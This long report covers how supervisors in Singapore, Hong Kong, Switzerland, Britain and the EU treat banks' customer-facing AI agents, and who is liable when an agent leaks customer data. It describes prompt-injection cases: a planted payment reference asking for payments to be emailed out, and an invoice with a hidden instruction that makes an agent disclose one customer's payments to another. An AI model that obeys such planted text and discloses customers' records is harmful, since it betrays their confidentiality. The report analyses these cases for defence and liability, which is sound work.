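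Suppose the bank gives its agent a mandate to search the logged-in customer's card payments from the last 90 days and to block her cards. She asks about the 84 euros, does not recognise the merchant and asks the agent to block her card. The model writes a tool call to do this, and the call goes to the checkpoint before it reaches the card system.

The checkpoint software confirms that the mandate includes blocking cards. It takes the customer number from the login session and confirms that the card belongs to that customer. The bank's policy requires her to press a confirmation button, so the software holds the call until she does. It then records the request, the rules it applied and the outcome, and passes the call on.

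The same checkpoint would treat other actions differently:

| Action the model proposes | What the checkpoint finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search for card payments of 84.00 euros | Within the mandate, and limited to her own records | Runs |
| Block the card | Within the mandate, and she has confirmed it | Runs |
| Refund the 84 euros | Outside the mandate, but the bank's policy allows an employee to approve it | Waits for an employee |
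| Email her last ten payments to an outside address, as a planted payment reference instructs | The mandate does not include email | Blocked |

As the last row shows, the main advantage of this design is that the email does not go out even if the planted text completely deceives the model. The check also keeps working if the provider changes the model.

According to Fintech News Singapore, the framework is aimed at agents that act on their own, for example by starting payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit applications. But many leaks of confidential information involve no such action. If a search tool returns an analyst's note about suspected fraud and the model repeats the note in its reply, a checkpoint that examines only payments and card blocks will miss the leak. The bank would have to treat every search and reply as an action too.

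Replies are the hardest of these to check, because fixed rules cannot reliably recognise a paraphrased fraud note. It is safer to keep fraud notes, like suspicious activity reports, where the agent's tools cannot access them.

The mandate can also be too broad. If it lets the agent fetch a year of payments to explain a single payment, the checkpoint will approve that search every time. The checkpoint's records also contain customer information.

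Baker McKenzie says SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and does not anticipate future rules. A Singapore bank can therefore launch an agent without such a checkpoint. After a leak, though, the bank might struggle to explain why it ignored a design that its own supervisor helped publish.

### "Know your agent"

MAS is also preparing for customers' own AI agents. On 19 November 2026 its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advised consumers not to give AI agents the login details to their financial accounts because the safeguards are insufficient. *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026) reports his reasoning that a bank cannot tell whether such an agent has the customer's full authority or whether it is following her instructions.

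JPMorgan and Citi reached a similar conclusion about passwords and barred outside agents from logging in. Chia wants agents to have an approved way to connect. MAS will develop a "know your agent" protocol that lets a bank identify an agent, whom it represents, its authority and mandate, its origin and its reliability. The bank could then decide what to permit and open a secure channel for that agent. *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* (Tan, 2026) also quotes Chia's acknowledgement that many institutions have no terms or channels for agents yet.

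Like the payment companies' designs, the protocol would need to limit what an agent may read as well as what it may spend. The first trials give little indication of whether it will. MAS and the Future of Finance Institute are setting up a sandbox, a supervised environment for experiments, to test payment services and corporate treasury management. In the treasury trial, an agent could monitor a company's cash and upcoming bills and decide when to move money, which would require it to read many records before making any transfer.

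### Hong Kong: a person in the loop, at first

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) has said more than most supervisors about what banks should tell customers. Its circular of 19 August 2024 on consumer protection and generative AI extends 2019 principles that covered older forms of AI. The circular applies to customer-facing systems, so it fits a bank's agent well.

Under the circular, a bank should disclose that it uses generative AI and explain the model's purpose and limitations. In the early stage of deployment, it should, where possible, let customers opt out and ask for a person to intervene. If it cannot offer an opt-out, it should give customers a way to have the AI's decisions reviewed.

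The HKMA also expects a "human-in-the-loop" approach in that early stage, in which a person keeps control of decision-making so that the output is accurate and not misleading. How this would work in a live chat is unclear. On a strict reading, an employee would have to approve every explanation of an 84 euro payment before the customer saw it, and the agent would hardly be faster than a telephone call. On a looser reading, the employee would approve only decisions, such as refusing a refund. The circular sets no end date for the early stage.

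Even the strict version would not prevent every leak, because an employee checking for accuracy might not notice that someone other than the customer was asking. That employee is also one more person who sees the customer's payments.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) wants banks to validate their models properly and define what an AI agent is for, so that nobody uses it for something else. For rules on access to data, it mainly refers banks to Hong Kong's privacy law and the privacy commissioner's guidance. The HKMA's circular is supervisory guidance, not legislation, but the HKMA can consider a bank's conduct when supervising it.

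In November 2024, the Securities and Futures Commission issued a separate circular for licensed investment firms that use language models. The commission treats investment recommendations as a high-risk use, so a person should review the model's output before the client receives it. A bank whose agent moves from explaining payments to recommending funds would need to consider much stricter expectations.

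### Switzerland: more attention to the model

The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, published Guidance 08/2024 on AI in December 2024. FINMA found that institutions were focusing more on data protection than on whether their models were correct, robust, unbiased and explainable.

Data protection and robustness are hard to separate for a bank's agent. A model that follows instructions in a payment reference isn't robust, and it may leak data as a result. If a bank assigns data protection to its lawyers and robustness to its model testers, each group might assume the other has covered prompt injection.

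FINMA's guidance recommends a central inventory of AI applications, a risk classification for each, clear responsibilities and independent review of important applications. It also describes tests before and during use, including tests of how a model responds to unusual or hostile inputs. A bank could cover hostile inputs by including planted payment references in its leak tests.

Under the guidance, a bank should be able to explain an application's results. With a language model, the bank may be able to show only which record the agent retrieved and which tool it used. The guidance sets no fixed point at which an employee must take over a conversation and includes no standard notice for customers.

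FINMA created no new duties with this guidance. Its stricter expectations on data are in Circular 2023/1, which explains how FINMA applies the law on operational risk. Banks must identify their critical data and restrict access to people who need it for their work. FINMA wrote the circular with staff and conventional systems in mind, but a bank that gave its agent access to every customer's records would struggle to reconcile that with the restriction on access.

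### Britain: existing rules and live tests

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial companies treat customers, has decided against special rules for AI. It relies mainly on the Consumer Duty, which requires companies to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and on rules that make named senior managers responsible for parts of the business. Both are binding and cover AI agents, though neither mentions them.

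These rules answer the five questions only indirectly. A bank must communicate clearly, but no FCA rule requires it to tell customers when an AI wrote a reply. It must also support customers properly, so an agent that leaves a fraud victim stuck in a loop and never passes her to an employee would probably breach the Duty. The rules give customers no general right to speak to a person and don't list the records an agent may read.

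Supervisors can punish poor data security under old, general rules. In 2023 the FCA fined Equifax's British company about £11 million after hackers stole the data of 13.8 million people in Britain. The company had outsourced processing of the data to its American parent and failed to oversee the data's security. The FCA relied on its general principles, without needing a law on hacking or cloud computing. It could apply the same principles to a bank that sent customer records to a model provider and never checked what the provider kept.

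Banks that want more certainty can apply for AI Live Testing, in which the FCA and a technical partner help companies evaluate and monitor AI systems they are ready to use with customers. The FCA also learns what goes wrong in practice. The first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The scheme is voluntary, and the usual rules still apply to participants.

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the financial authorities' "wait and see" approach to AI and warned that it exposed consumers to potentially serious harm. It wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI. The FCA argues that detailed rules would soon be out of date. That is a good reason not to specify a test method, since models change every few months, but the argument is weaker against advising that an agent should be able to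 open only the logged-in customer's records, because that advice would hold for any model.

The PRA's statement on model risk, SS1/23, adds testing for some banks. The FCA belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum with the regulators for data protection, communications and competition. The forum published a paper on agentic AI in 2026. Claw Times, an anonymous website, counts seven areas of compliance risk in the paper, including fragmented accountability and "black box" decisions. The paper covers possible future problems and imposes no duties.

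### What the EU's AI Act requires of a bank chatbot

The main duty for an ordinary bank chatbot is in article 50 of the EU AI Act. People must know by the time of their first interaction that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and a breach can lead to a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

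The duty falls on the "provider", which under the Act means whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The provider of a bank-branded agent will often be the bank, even if Google or OpenAI runs the model.

A label such as "AI assistant" above the text box probably satisfies article 50. But it does little for bank secrecy or data protection, because it doesn't disclose that another company will receive the details of the customer's 84 euro payment. The bank needs to take more care with a telephone agent, because a caller may mistake a natural-sounding voice for an employee's. If the software also infers the caller's emotions from her voice, the bank has to tell her that too.

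The EU AI Act's demanding requirements apply to high-risk systems. They cover risk management, data governance, logs, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year, and for uses such as credit scoring they now start on 2 December 2027.

Under the Act, an agent is a high-risk system if it assesses whether a person is creditworthy, but not if it only explains payments and blocks cards. Suppose the 84 euros have left the customer short and she asks for a small loan. If the agent passes her application to the bank's existing credit model, that model is the high-risk system. If the language model assesses whether she can repay, the agent is likely to be high-risk. The Act excludes systems for detecting financial fraud from the high-risk category.

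The Act classifies systems mainly by what they decide about people. This works poorly for protecting confidentiality, because a chatbot that decides nothing can still read years of payment records. No article of the Act limits such a chatbot to one customer's records.

### The EU's stronger rules are about computer systems

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is more useful to European banks. It covers their computer systems in general and does not mention language models.

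The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires a bank to limit access to its information and systems to what legitimate, approved functions need. This supports giving the agent a search tool that can open only the logged-in customer's records. The bank must also record, test, assess and approve changes to its systems through a controlled process, so a change to the agent's model should go through the bank's ordinary approval process. Systems that support critical or important functions must be tested at least once a year.

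The contract with a technology supplier must cover data protection, confidentiality, and where the supplier stores and processes data. European supervisors can also oversee some suppliers directly. The companies they designated as critical in November 2025 include the European businesses of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, all of which host language models. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic were not on that list.

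The banking authorities have added little about customer-facing agents. In November 2025 the European Banking Authority (EBA) compared the AI Act with EU banking and payments law, focusing mostly on credit scoring. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, included their use of AI, particularly generative AI, in its priorities for 2026 to 2028. Those priorities set out what supervisors will examine but include no guidance on how to build an agent.

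### International bodies

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities for the G20, issued guidance on AI in 2026. It has no power over individual banks, so its recommendations take effect only if national supervisors adopt them. It focuses on the stability of the whole financial system. In its 2024 report on AI, it identified banks' dependence on a few suppliers as a vulnerability, along with cyber risk and weak data governance.

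Dependence on a few suppliers also threatens confidentiality. If dozens of banks use the same model provider, one break-in could expose customers of every bank. But guidance written for systemic risk is unlikely to stop an AI agent from disclosing confidential information to the wrong person, because a single such reply does not affect financial stability.

*In data we trust?*, published in March 2026 by the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports supervisors, discusses gaps in the rules on data. Older international standards show why such gaps exist. The Basel Committee's 2013 principles on risk data, for example, are meant to ensure that large banks can add up their exposures accurately and quickly. A bank could follow them fully without deciding who may read a chat transcript or whether an agent may keep a note about a customer's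 divorce.

### The answers compared

The table separates rules that bind banks from guidance and industry papers. Its entries on data, human oversight and customer information in the Singapore guidelines are based on the November 2025 draft.

| Text | Data the agent may reach | Tests before launch | When a person steps in | What customers learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding rules** | | | | |
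| EU AI Act, ordinary chatbot | No specific limit | None specified | No requirement | That they are dealing with AI |
| EU AI Act, credit scoring (from December 2027) | Data governance rules | Accuracy, robustness and security | Human oversight required | That the bank uses a high-risk system in decisions about them |
| EU DORA | What approved functions need | Controlled tests of system changes | No specific point | No AI notice |
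| UK Consumer Duty and FCA principles | No list; adequate controls required | No AI-specific test | When good support requires it | Clear information, but no AI notice |
| **Supervisors' guidance** | | | | |
| Singapore, MAS guidelines (from October 2027) | No list; data fit for purpose | Controls in proportion to risk, by October 2028 | Oversight in proportion to risk | More explanation where the effect is significant |
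| Hong Kong, HKMA circular | Refers to privacy law | Proper validation | In the early stage, and on request where possible | Use, purpose and limitations of the AI |
| Switzerland, FINMA 08/2024 | No list; emphasis on data quality | Correctness, robustness and stability | No fixed point | No standard notice; results should be explainable |
| **Industry paper** | | | | |
| Singapore, SAFR | What the agent's mandate permits | Focuses on checks during use | When a checkpoint sends an action for review | No customer notice among its three parts |

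## Who is liable when software discloses customer data?

The bank is usually liable when its AI agent shows a customer's payments to the wrong person. Software is not a legal person, so it cannot owe a duty or pay damages, and courts have to attribute its acts to a person or company. The bank is the obvious choice because it offers the agent under its own name. Whether it can recover the damages from its suppliers depends mainly on its contracts. The customer may receive very little, because the harm from one exposed payment is hard to value.

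Courts treated programs as their users' tools long before language models existed. McCarthy Tétrault's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) cites an American case from 1972 in which an insurer had to honour a policy renewal that its computer had issued. In a later Canadian case, the judge wrote that "liability is not avoided by automating the actions in question".

Those programs followed fixed rules. Nobody writes a language model's replies in advance, so it is harder to say that the bank intended any particular reply. In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide how to assess knowledge when a trading program dealt in cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. It looked at the programmer's state of mind, because the program could only do what he had programmed it to do. That approach does not work for a model whose developers cannot predict what it will write. Most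 civil claims over a leak do not depend on what anyone knew or intended, although some criminal secrecy offences do.

### What Moffatt v. Air Canada decided

Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested that he could apply for the lower fare after travelling. Another page on the website contradicted this, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

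Moffatt brought a small claim against Air Canada in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and called the argument remarkable. It ruled in February 2024 that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, according to *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024).

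The Moffatt decision does not bind other courts, and it only partly answers a case about leaked data. Moffatt relied on a false statement and lost a sum calculable from the fares. When an agent shows one customer another's payments, the information may be accurate, and the customer whose payments were disclosed never sees the reply, so she has no claim for misrepresentation. The ruling helps her more narrowly, by holding that a company is responsible for what its chatbot writes.

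The tribunal also required only reasonable care of Air Canada. McCarthy Tétrault points out that the airline gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, and that it might have defended itself by explaining how the chatbot was trained and tested. A bank with good test records would have a better defence to a claim of negligence.

No published decision appears to concern a bank's AI agent that revealed a customer's records. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg issued an interim order against xAI after its chatbot Grok falsely wrote on X that a campaign group received taxpayers' money. The court attributed the statement to xAI.

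Software suppliers can also be sued. In Mobley v. Workday (2024), a federal court in California let a job applicant sue Workday, whose software had screened his applications, because employers had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting candidates to that software. That was an early ruling under discrimination law, so it does not establish that a model provider is liable for a leak.

### One leak and everyone involved

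Suppose customer B uploads an invoice and asks his bank's agent whether he has paid it. A stranger has hidden an instruction in the invoice, which is to search the payments of customer A, number 4471, and email them to an outside address. The agent has no email tool, but its search tool accepts a customer number written by the model, so the reply to B lists A's payments, including her payment of 84 euros.

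| Party | Main grounds for liability | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Contract, confidentiality and data protection law | Liable, but A may receive little |
| Firm that built the agent | Its contract with the bank | Liable to the bank if the missing check broke the contract |
| Model provider | Its contract with the bank; a processor's duties | Probably not liable just because the model followed the invoice |
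| Attacker | Confidentiality and computer crime law | Liable, if anyone can find them |
| Customer B | Confidentiality, if he knowingly spreads A's data | Not liable for uploading the invoice |
| Customer A | None, but carelessness could weaken her claim | Did nothing wrong |

### Contract and confidentiality in England

In England, A's simplest claim is for breach of contract, because she does not need to prove that anyone was careless. But contract law rarely compensates distress, so without a financial loss she may win only nominal damages, as the customer did in *Primary Group*.

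Claims for breach of confidence and misuse of private information can compensate distress, but they require a wrongful act by the bank. In Warren v DSG Retail (2021), the High Court struck out such claims against a retailer that hackers had attacked. The retailer had allegedly failed to protect the data, but it had not disclosed or misused the data itself. A bank is in a weaker position if its own agent discloses one customer's payments in a chat with another customer.

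The bank could reply that the attacker caused the disclosure. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an expert panel chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, considered this kind of argument in a legal statement in July 2026. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the panel drew a comparison with a knife manufacturer, which is not generally liable when a criminal misuses a knife. A company that develops or deploys AI may likewise escape liability for an attacker's misuse, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company should have prevented the misuse.

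That exception probably covers the leak to B, because the bank could have prevented it by taking the customer number from the login session. The UKJT's statement is not binding, but courts are likely to consider it.

### Can a bank be vicariously liable for software?

An employer is vicariously liable for some wrongs by its employees, even if it was not at fault. The UK Supreme Court considered the limits of this rule in *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants*. Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor at the supermarket chain, had received a verbal warning for minor misconduct. He later copied colleagues' payroll data to a personal USB stick and published it online.

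In 2020 the court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because Skelton was pursuing a personal vendetta rather than his employer's business. It also held that data protection law does not rule out vicarious liability. A bank could still be liable for an employee who carelessly sends a customer's statement to the wrong person.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the UKJT concluded that a company cannot be vicariously liable for an AI tool, because vicarious liability requires another legal person who is itself liable, and the tool is not a legal person. The company can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses the tool carelessly.

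This could make some claims harder when a bank replaces staff with an agent. If a well-trained clerk carelessly tells customer B about customer A's payments, the bank is liable for the clerk's negligence. If the agent does the same, A has to show that the bank or someone working for it was careless. In either case, A cannot normally recover damages in negligence for distress that falls short of a psychiatric illness.

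A bank may be liable if its duty is "non-delegable", meaning that it cannot discharge the duty by giving the work to somebody else. The UKJT's examples are an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. The UKJT considers a party with such a duty likely to be liable for harm caused by AI even without negligence. It is unclear whether a bank's duty of confidentiality is non-delegable, but customers can already claim under the contract without proving fault.

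Causation may also be difficult to prove if the leak depended on a poorly designed search tool, a missing filter and a model that followed the planted text. According to Mishcon de Reya, the UKJT sees no reason in principle why courts could not apply the "material contribution" rule. The rule sometimes lets a claimant succeed when several parties' breaches contributed to a single harm, even if none was enough to cause it alone.

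### Compensation under the GDPR

Article 82 of the GDPR gives A a better claim than English negligence law does. She must prove that someone infringed the regulation and that the infringement caused her material or non-material damage. The bank is presumed to be at fault unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible.

The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) has interpreted that defence narrowly. In a case against the legal information company juris, a customer kept receiving advertising after he had objected. The company blamed an employee who had allegedly ignored its instructions. The CJEU held that a company cannot escape liability merely by blaming someone who acts under its authority. A bank would probably also fail if it argued that its agent had ignored the system instructions.

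A data controller may have to compensate victims of a criminal attack unless it proves that it was in no way responsible for the damage, according to the CJEU's *Cybercrime* (2023), a press release about the hacked Bulgarian tax agency.

The closest precedent, the CJEU's *IP v Quirin Privatbank AG* (2025), also involves a bank and the wrong recipient. A man had applied for a job at a German bank through a professional networking site, and a bank employee sent a message about his salary expectations to one of the applicant's former colleagues. He feared that the colleague would pass the details on to employers, and he felt humiliated that someone else knew his salary negotiations had failed.

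A regional court awarded the claimant 1,000 euros, but an appeal court removed the award because he had not proved specific harm. The CJEU then ruled that even slight fear or annoyance can count as non-material damage if the claimant proves that the disclosure caused it. Courts must not consider how serious the bank's fault was when they set the amount of compensation.

For small harms, the court has accepted minimal compensation, and even an apology, if that fully makes up for the harm. In a 2024 case about data scraped from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that 100 euros could be appropriate for a mere loss of control over the data. If an agent exposed the payments of 20,000 customers and each received that amount, the bank would pay 2 million euros.

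What the recipient learned also matters. In MediaMarktSaturn (2024), an electronics shop mistakenly gave a customer's paperwork to another customer and recovered it within about half an hour. The CJEU held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse was not enough to establish harm if nobody had read the data. In the running example, B has seen the payments. A may have trouble proving any harm if B is a stranger who closes the chat, but her fear of misuse has a much stronger basis if he is her former partner and now knows where she shops.

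### The British dispute over minor harm

British courts have not finally settled whether a customer's harm must be serious for a claim to succeed. *Farley v Paymaster*, which reached the Court of Appeal in 2025, involved a pension administrator that had posted more than 750 police officers' benefit statements to old addresses. The statements included dates of birth, national insurance numbers and salary details. By the time of the High Court hearing, each claimant was seeking £1,250.

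The High Court struck out most of the claims because only 14 claimants had an arguable case that anyone had opened and read their statement. The other 432 appealed. The Court of Appeal held that they did not need to prove that anyone had read their statements to show an infringement, and that data protection law has no minimum level of seriousness. But their fears had to be well founded, and a court would need to check this case by case.

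One officer's old address belonged to his former partner's parents, and he worried about what she might do with details of his income. His fear is easier to justify than a general worry about identity theft.

The administrator appealed again, and the UK Supreme Court heard *Michael Farley and 431 others v Paymaster (1836) Limited* on 7 and 8 October 2026. The court must decide whether data protection claims have to meet a threshold of seriousness, and it does not appear to have ruled yet. If it introduces a threshold, many British customers whose payment details reach one stranger will probably receive no compensation under data protection law.

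### Regulatory fines

A data protection authority can fine the bank whether or not A claims compensation. The maximum fine for breaking the GDPR's security rules is 10 million euros or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and both figures double for breaking its basic principles. Unlike compensation, the fine depends partly on how serious the fault was.

IEU Monitoring summarises an EU ruling that a company is liable for infringements by anyone acting on its behalf in the course of its business, even if management knew nothing about them. The company itself must have infringed the GDPR intentionally or negligently, but the authority does not need to identify a careless employee, whereas a prosecutor usually must under Swiss bank secrecy law.

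A bank can also be fined for what a supplier does on its behalf. According to Ravia and Hammer, the exceptions include cases where the supplier acts for its own purposes or against the bank's instructions. If a model provider secretly trained on A's chats, the bank might avoid a fine for the training.

### The suppliers, the attacker and the customers

A can claim compensation directly from a processor under article 82, but only if the processor broke the GDPR's duties for processors or ignored the controller's lawful instructions. The fact that the model followed text in an invoice does not by itself mean that its provider did either. A would have a stronger claim if a thief had stolen her chat from the provider after the provider should have deleted it.

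A supplier to a French music streaming service kept copies of users' data after its contract had ended, and some of the data later appeared for sale on the dark web. A user sued the streaming service. Allnutt and Becker (2026) report in *GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU* that Germany's Federal Court of Justice confirmed in November 2025 that losing control of data can be harm in itself. A bank should therefore check that its provider has deleted old prompts.

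If both the bank and the provider are responsible for the same harm, the customer can claim the full amount from either. Whichever pays can then recover the other's share.

The firm that built the agent may fall outside article 82. If it wrote the search tool but never handles customers' data, it is not a processor. The bank can still sue it under their contract for leaving out an obvious check. According to Freshfields, the UKJT expects careless developers of narrowly targeted applications to be liable more often than developers of general-purpose models. But the UKJT also thinks it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for an AI's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

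The attacker is the clearest wrongdoer but often the hardest to find. Customer B did nothing wrong by uploading an invoice that looked normal, but once he realises the payments belong to someone else, English law can require him to keep them confidential.

A customer's own carelessness can reduce or defeat her claim. In the CJEU's *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), a man signed up for an optician's newsletter and soon afterwards demanded a copy of his data. The optician accused him of doing this systematically to obtain compensation. The court ruled that a claimant gets no compensation if their own conduct was the determining cause of the damage.

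That ruling concerned someone who had allegedly engineered a claim, so it is weak support for a bank whose customer merely left her phone unlocked. English courts could hold the bank liable but reduce her damages for contributory negligence. Sharing a password with one's own AI agent raises separate questions.

### Why harm is hard to prove in American courts

An American customer cannot sue under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, so she must rely mainly on state law. To bring her claim in federal court, she must also have suffered a "concrete" harm. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals. The Supreme Court let only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other companies claim damages for this error. It held that the error had caused the other 6,332 no concrete harm.

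This seems to help A, because another customer did see her payments. But the federal appeals court in Atlanta took a narrow view of disclosure in Hunstein v. Preferred Collection (2022). A debt collector had sent details of a man's debt to a company that printed its letters. The court found no concrete harm, because the collector had not made the information public. One customer who reads another's payments in a private chat may not count as the public either.

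Other courts are more willing to let people sue. In 2023, the federal appeals court in New York allowed a former employee to sue after hackers obtained her Social Security number. State courts can set their own requirements, but A may still need to prove a loss to win damages for negligence. Many American banks require private arbitration of disputes in their terms.

Some statutes set damages in advance. California lets consumers claim roughly $100 to $800 each when poor security exposes certain unencrypted data, such as a name with a Social Security number. A merchant's name and an amount of 84 euros would not qualify. Wiretap laws allow larger sums, but they apply when a supplier intercepts a conversation, not when a reply goes to the wrong person.

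### A bank can outsource the task but not the responsibility

Supervisors hold a bank responsible even when its supplier made the mistake. Under Article 28 of DORA, the EU's law on financial companies' computer systems, a bank that uses an outside technology supplier remains fully responsible for meeting its legal duties. The bank must assess the supplier before signing a contract and keep a register of all such contracts. It also needs an exit plan for suppliers that support critical or important functions.

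The US Federal Reserve, OCC and Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation similarly stated in June 2023 guidance that using a supplier does not diminish a bank's responsibility to operate safely and obey the law. They ask banks to check suppliers in proportion to the risk, from selection to the end of the contract. The guidance is not binding in itself, and the agencies proposed an updated version in 2026.

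These rules let supervisors act against the bank without first settling whether the bank, the builder or the model provider caused the leak, but they do not give A compensation. They also cover subcontractors, since a bank may buy its agent from one company that runs another company's model on a third company's computers.

### What provider contracts cover

The bank will want its suppliers to share the cost of a leak, but standard contracts limit how much they pay. An opinion piece in American Banker puts the usual cap at 12 months of fees. Suppose a bank pays its provider 600,000 euros a year and a fault by the provider leads to 2 million euros in compensation. Under that cap, the bank would have to cover at least 1.4 million euros itself. Many contracts also exclude indirect losses, so the bank bears those too, and the parties may argue about whether fines and the cost of notifying customers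 count as indirect.

The cap limits only what the bank can recover from the provider. A did not sign the contract, so the cap cannot reduce her claim against the provider under the GDPR.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from particular claims. The large model providers offer indemnities to business customers, but mainly for copyright claims over the model's output. A bank should check whether the indemnity in its contract also covers a claim by a customer whose payments appeared in someone else's chat.

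Large technology contracts often have a separate, higher liability cap for data breaches, and asking for one is probably the most valuable change a bank can request. The 2023 American guidance advises banks to consider whether a liability limit is proportionate to the loss they might suffer. Smaller banks have less bargaining power and may have to accept the standard terms, but they can reduce the possible loss by sending the provider less data.

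Audit rights are easier to obtain because the law requires some of them. Under article 30 of DORA, contracts for critical or important functions must let the bank and its supervisor inspect the supplier. An agent that only explains payments might not count as such a function, since customers could still use the rest of the app if the agent failed. But article 28 of the GDPR requires every processor to allow audits, including one that handles only payment questions.

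Cloud companies prefer to provide independent auditors' reports rather than allow inspections by each client, because thousands of separate inspections would disrupt their work and could expose other clients' data. Such a report can show whether the provider deletes prompts on time, but it doesn't cover whether the bank's own search tool accepts the wrong customer number.

The GDPR presumes fault, so after a leak the bank also needs evidence that it was not at fault. DORA requires suppliers to help with incidents, free or at a price agreed in advance, but a supplier may have few records to share if the bank chose zero data retention. The bank should therefore keep its own log of tool calls, model versions and permission checks, without storing more of the conversation than it needs.

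A bank could try to limit its liability in its terms with customers. In Switzerland, CDBF notes, a judge could strike out a clause that excludes liability for the bank's own slight negligence. The bank can exclude liability for an auxiliary's slight negligence, so it has a reason to describe the model provider as an auxiliary.

### Does product liability cover leaked data?

The EU's Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of negligence. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software and AI systems, even if customers use them over the internet.

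The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive mostly does not cover leaked data. It gives individuals a right to compensation for death, personal injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data they do not use professionally. Its introductory text distinguishes destroyed or corrupted data from leaked data and states that a privacy infringement does not by itself trigger liability. If a bank's AI agent shows one customer's payments to another customer, the data have been leaked but not destroyed or corrupted.

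A customer might have a claim if the leak made her ill, because personal injury includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, though not ordinary distress. For example, a former partner might use the leaked payment data to find her, and she might develop an anxiety disorder as a result. She would have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused her illness.

The directive does not apply in Britain. According to Freshfields, the UKJT thinks strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers AI mainly when the AI is part of a physical product. The Law Commission is reviewing the Act, including how it should treat software.

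The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The directive would have helped claimants get evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. It would have helped A less than other people harmed by AI, because the GDPR already presumes the bank's fault and an agent that only explains payments is not a high-risk system.

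### What insurers exclude

Insurance may not cover the remaining cost. According to American Banker, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued clauses that let them exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies starting in January 2026. The article also cites a report that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025.

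These exclusions probably matter less for a leak than they first appear to, because American insurers have had standard clauses since 2014 for excluding the disclosure of confidential information from general liability policies. Banks usually buy separate cyber insurance for data breaches and professional liability cover for mistakes in their services. But the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broad AI exclusion for professional liability and some other policies, so a bank needs to read each policy.

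Whether a cyber insurance policy covers an accidental leak can also depend on its wording. If the policy requires unauthorised access to a computer system, it may cover the planted invoice because an attacker was involved. It may not cover a leak caused by a search tool that confuses two customers with the same name, although both leaks look the same to A. Some policies cover both by including any wrongful disclosure of personal data.

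Insurance for fines is even more limited. The FCA forbids British financial companies to insure against its penalties, and in many European countries it is doubtful whether a company can insure against GDPR fines.
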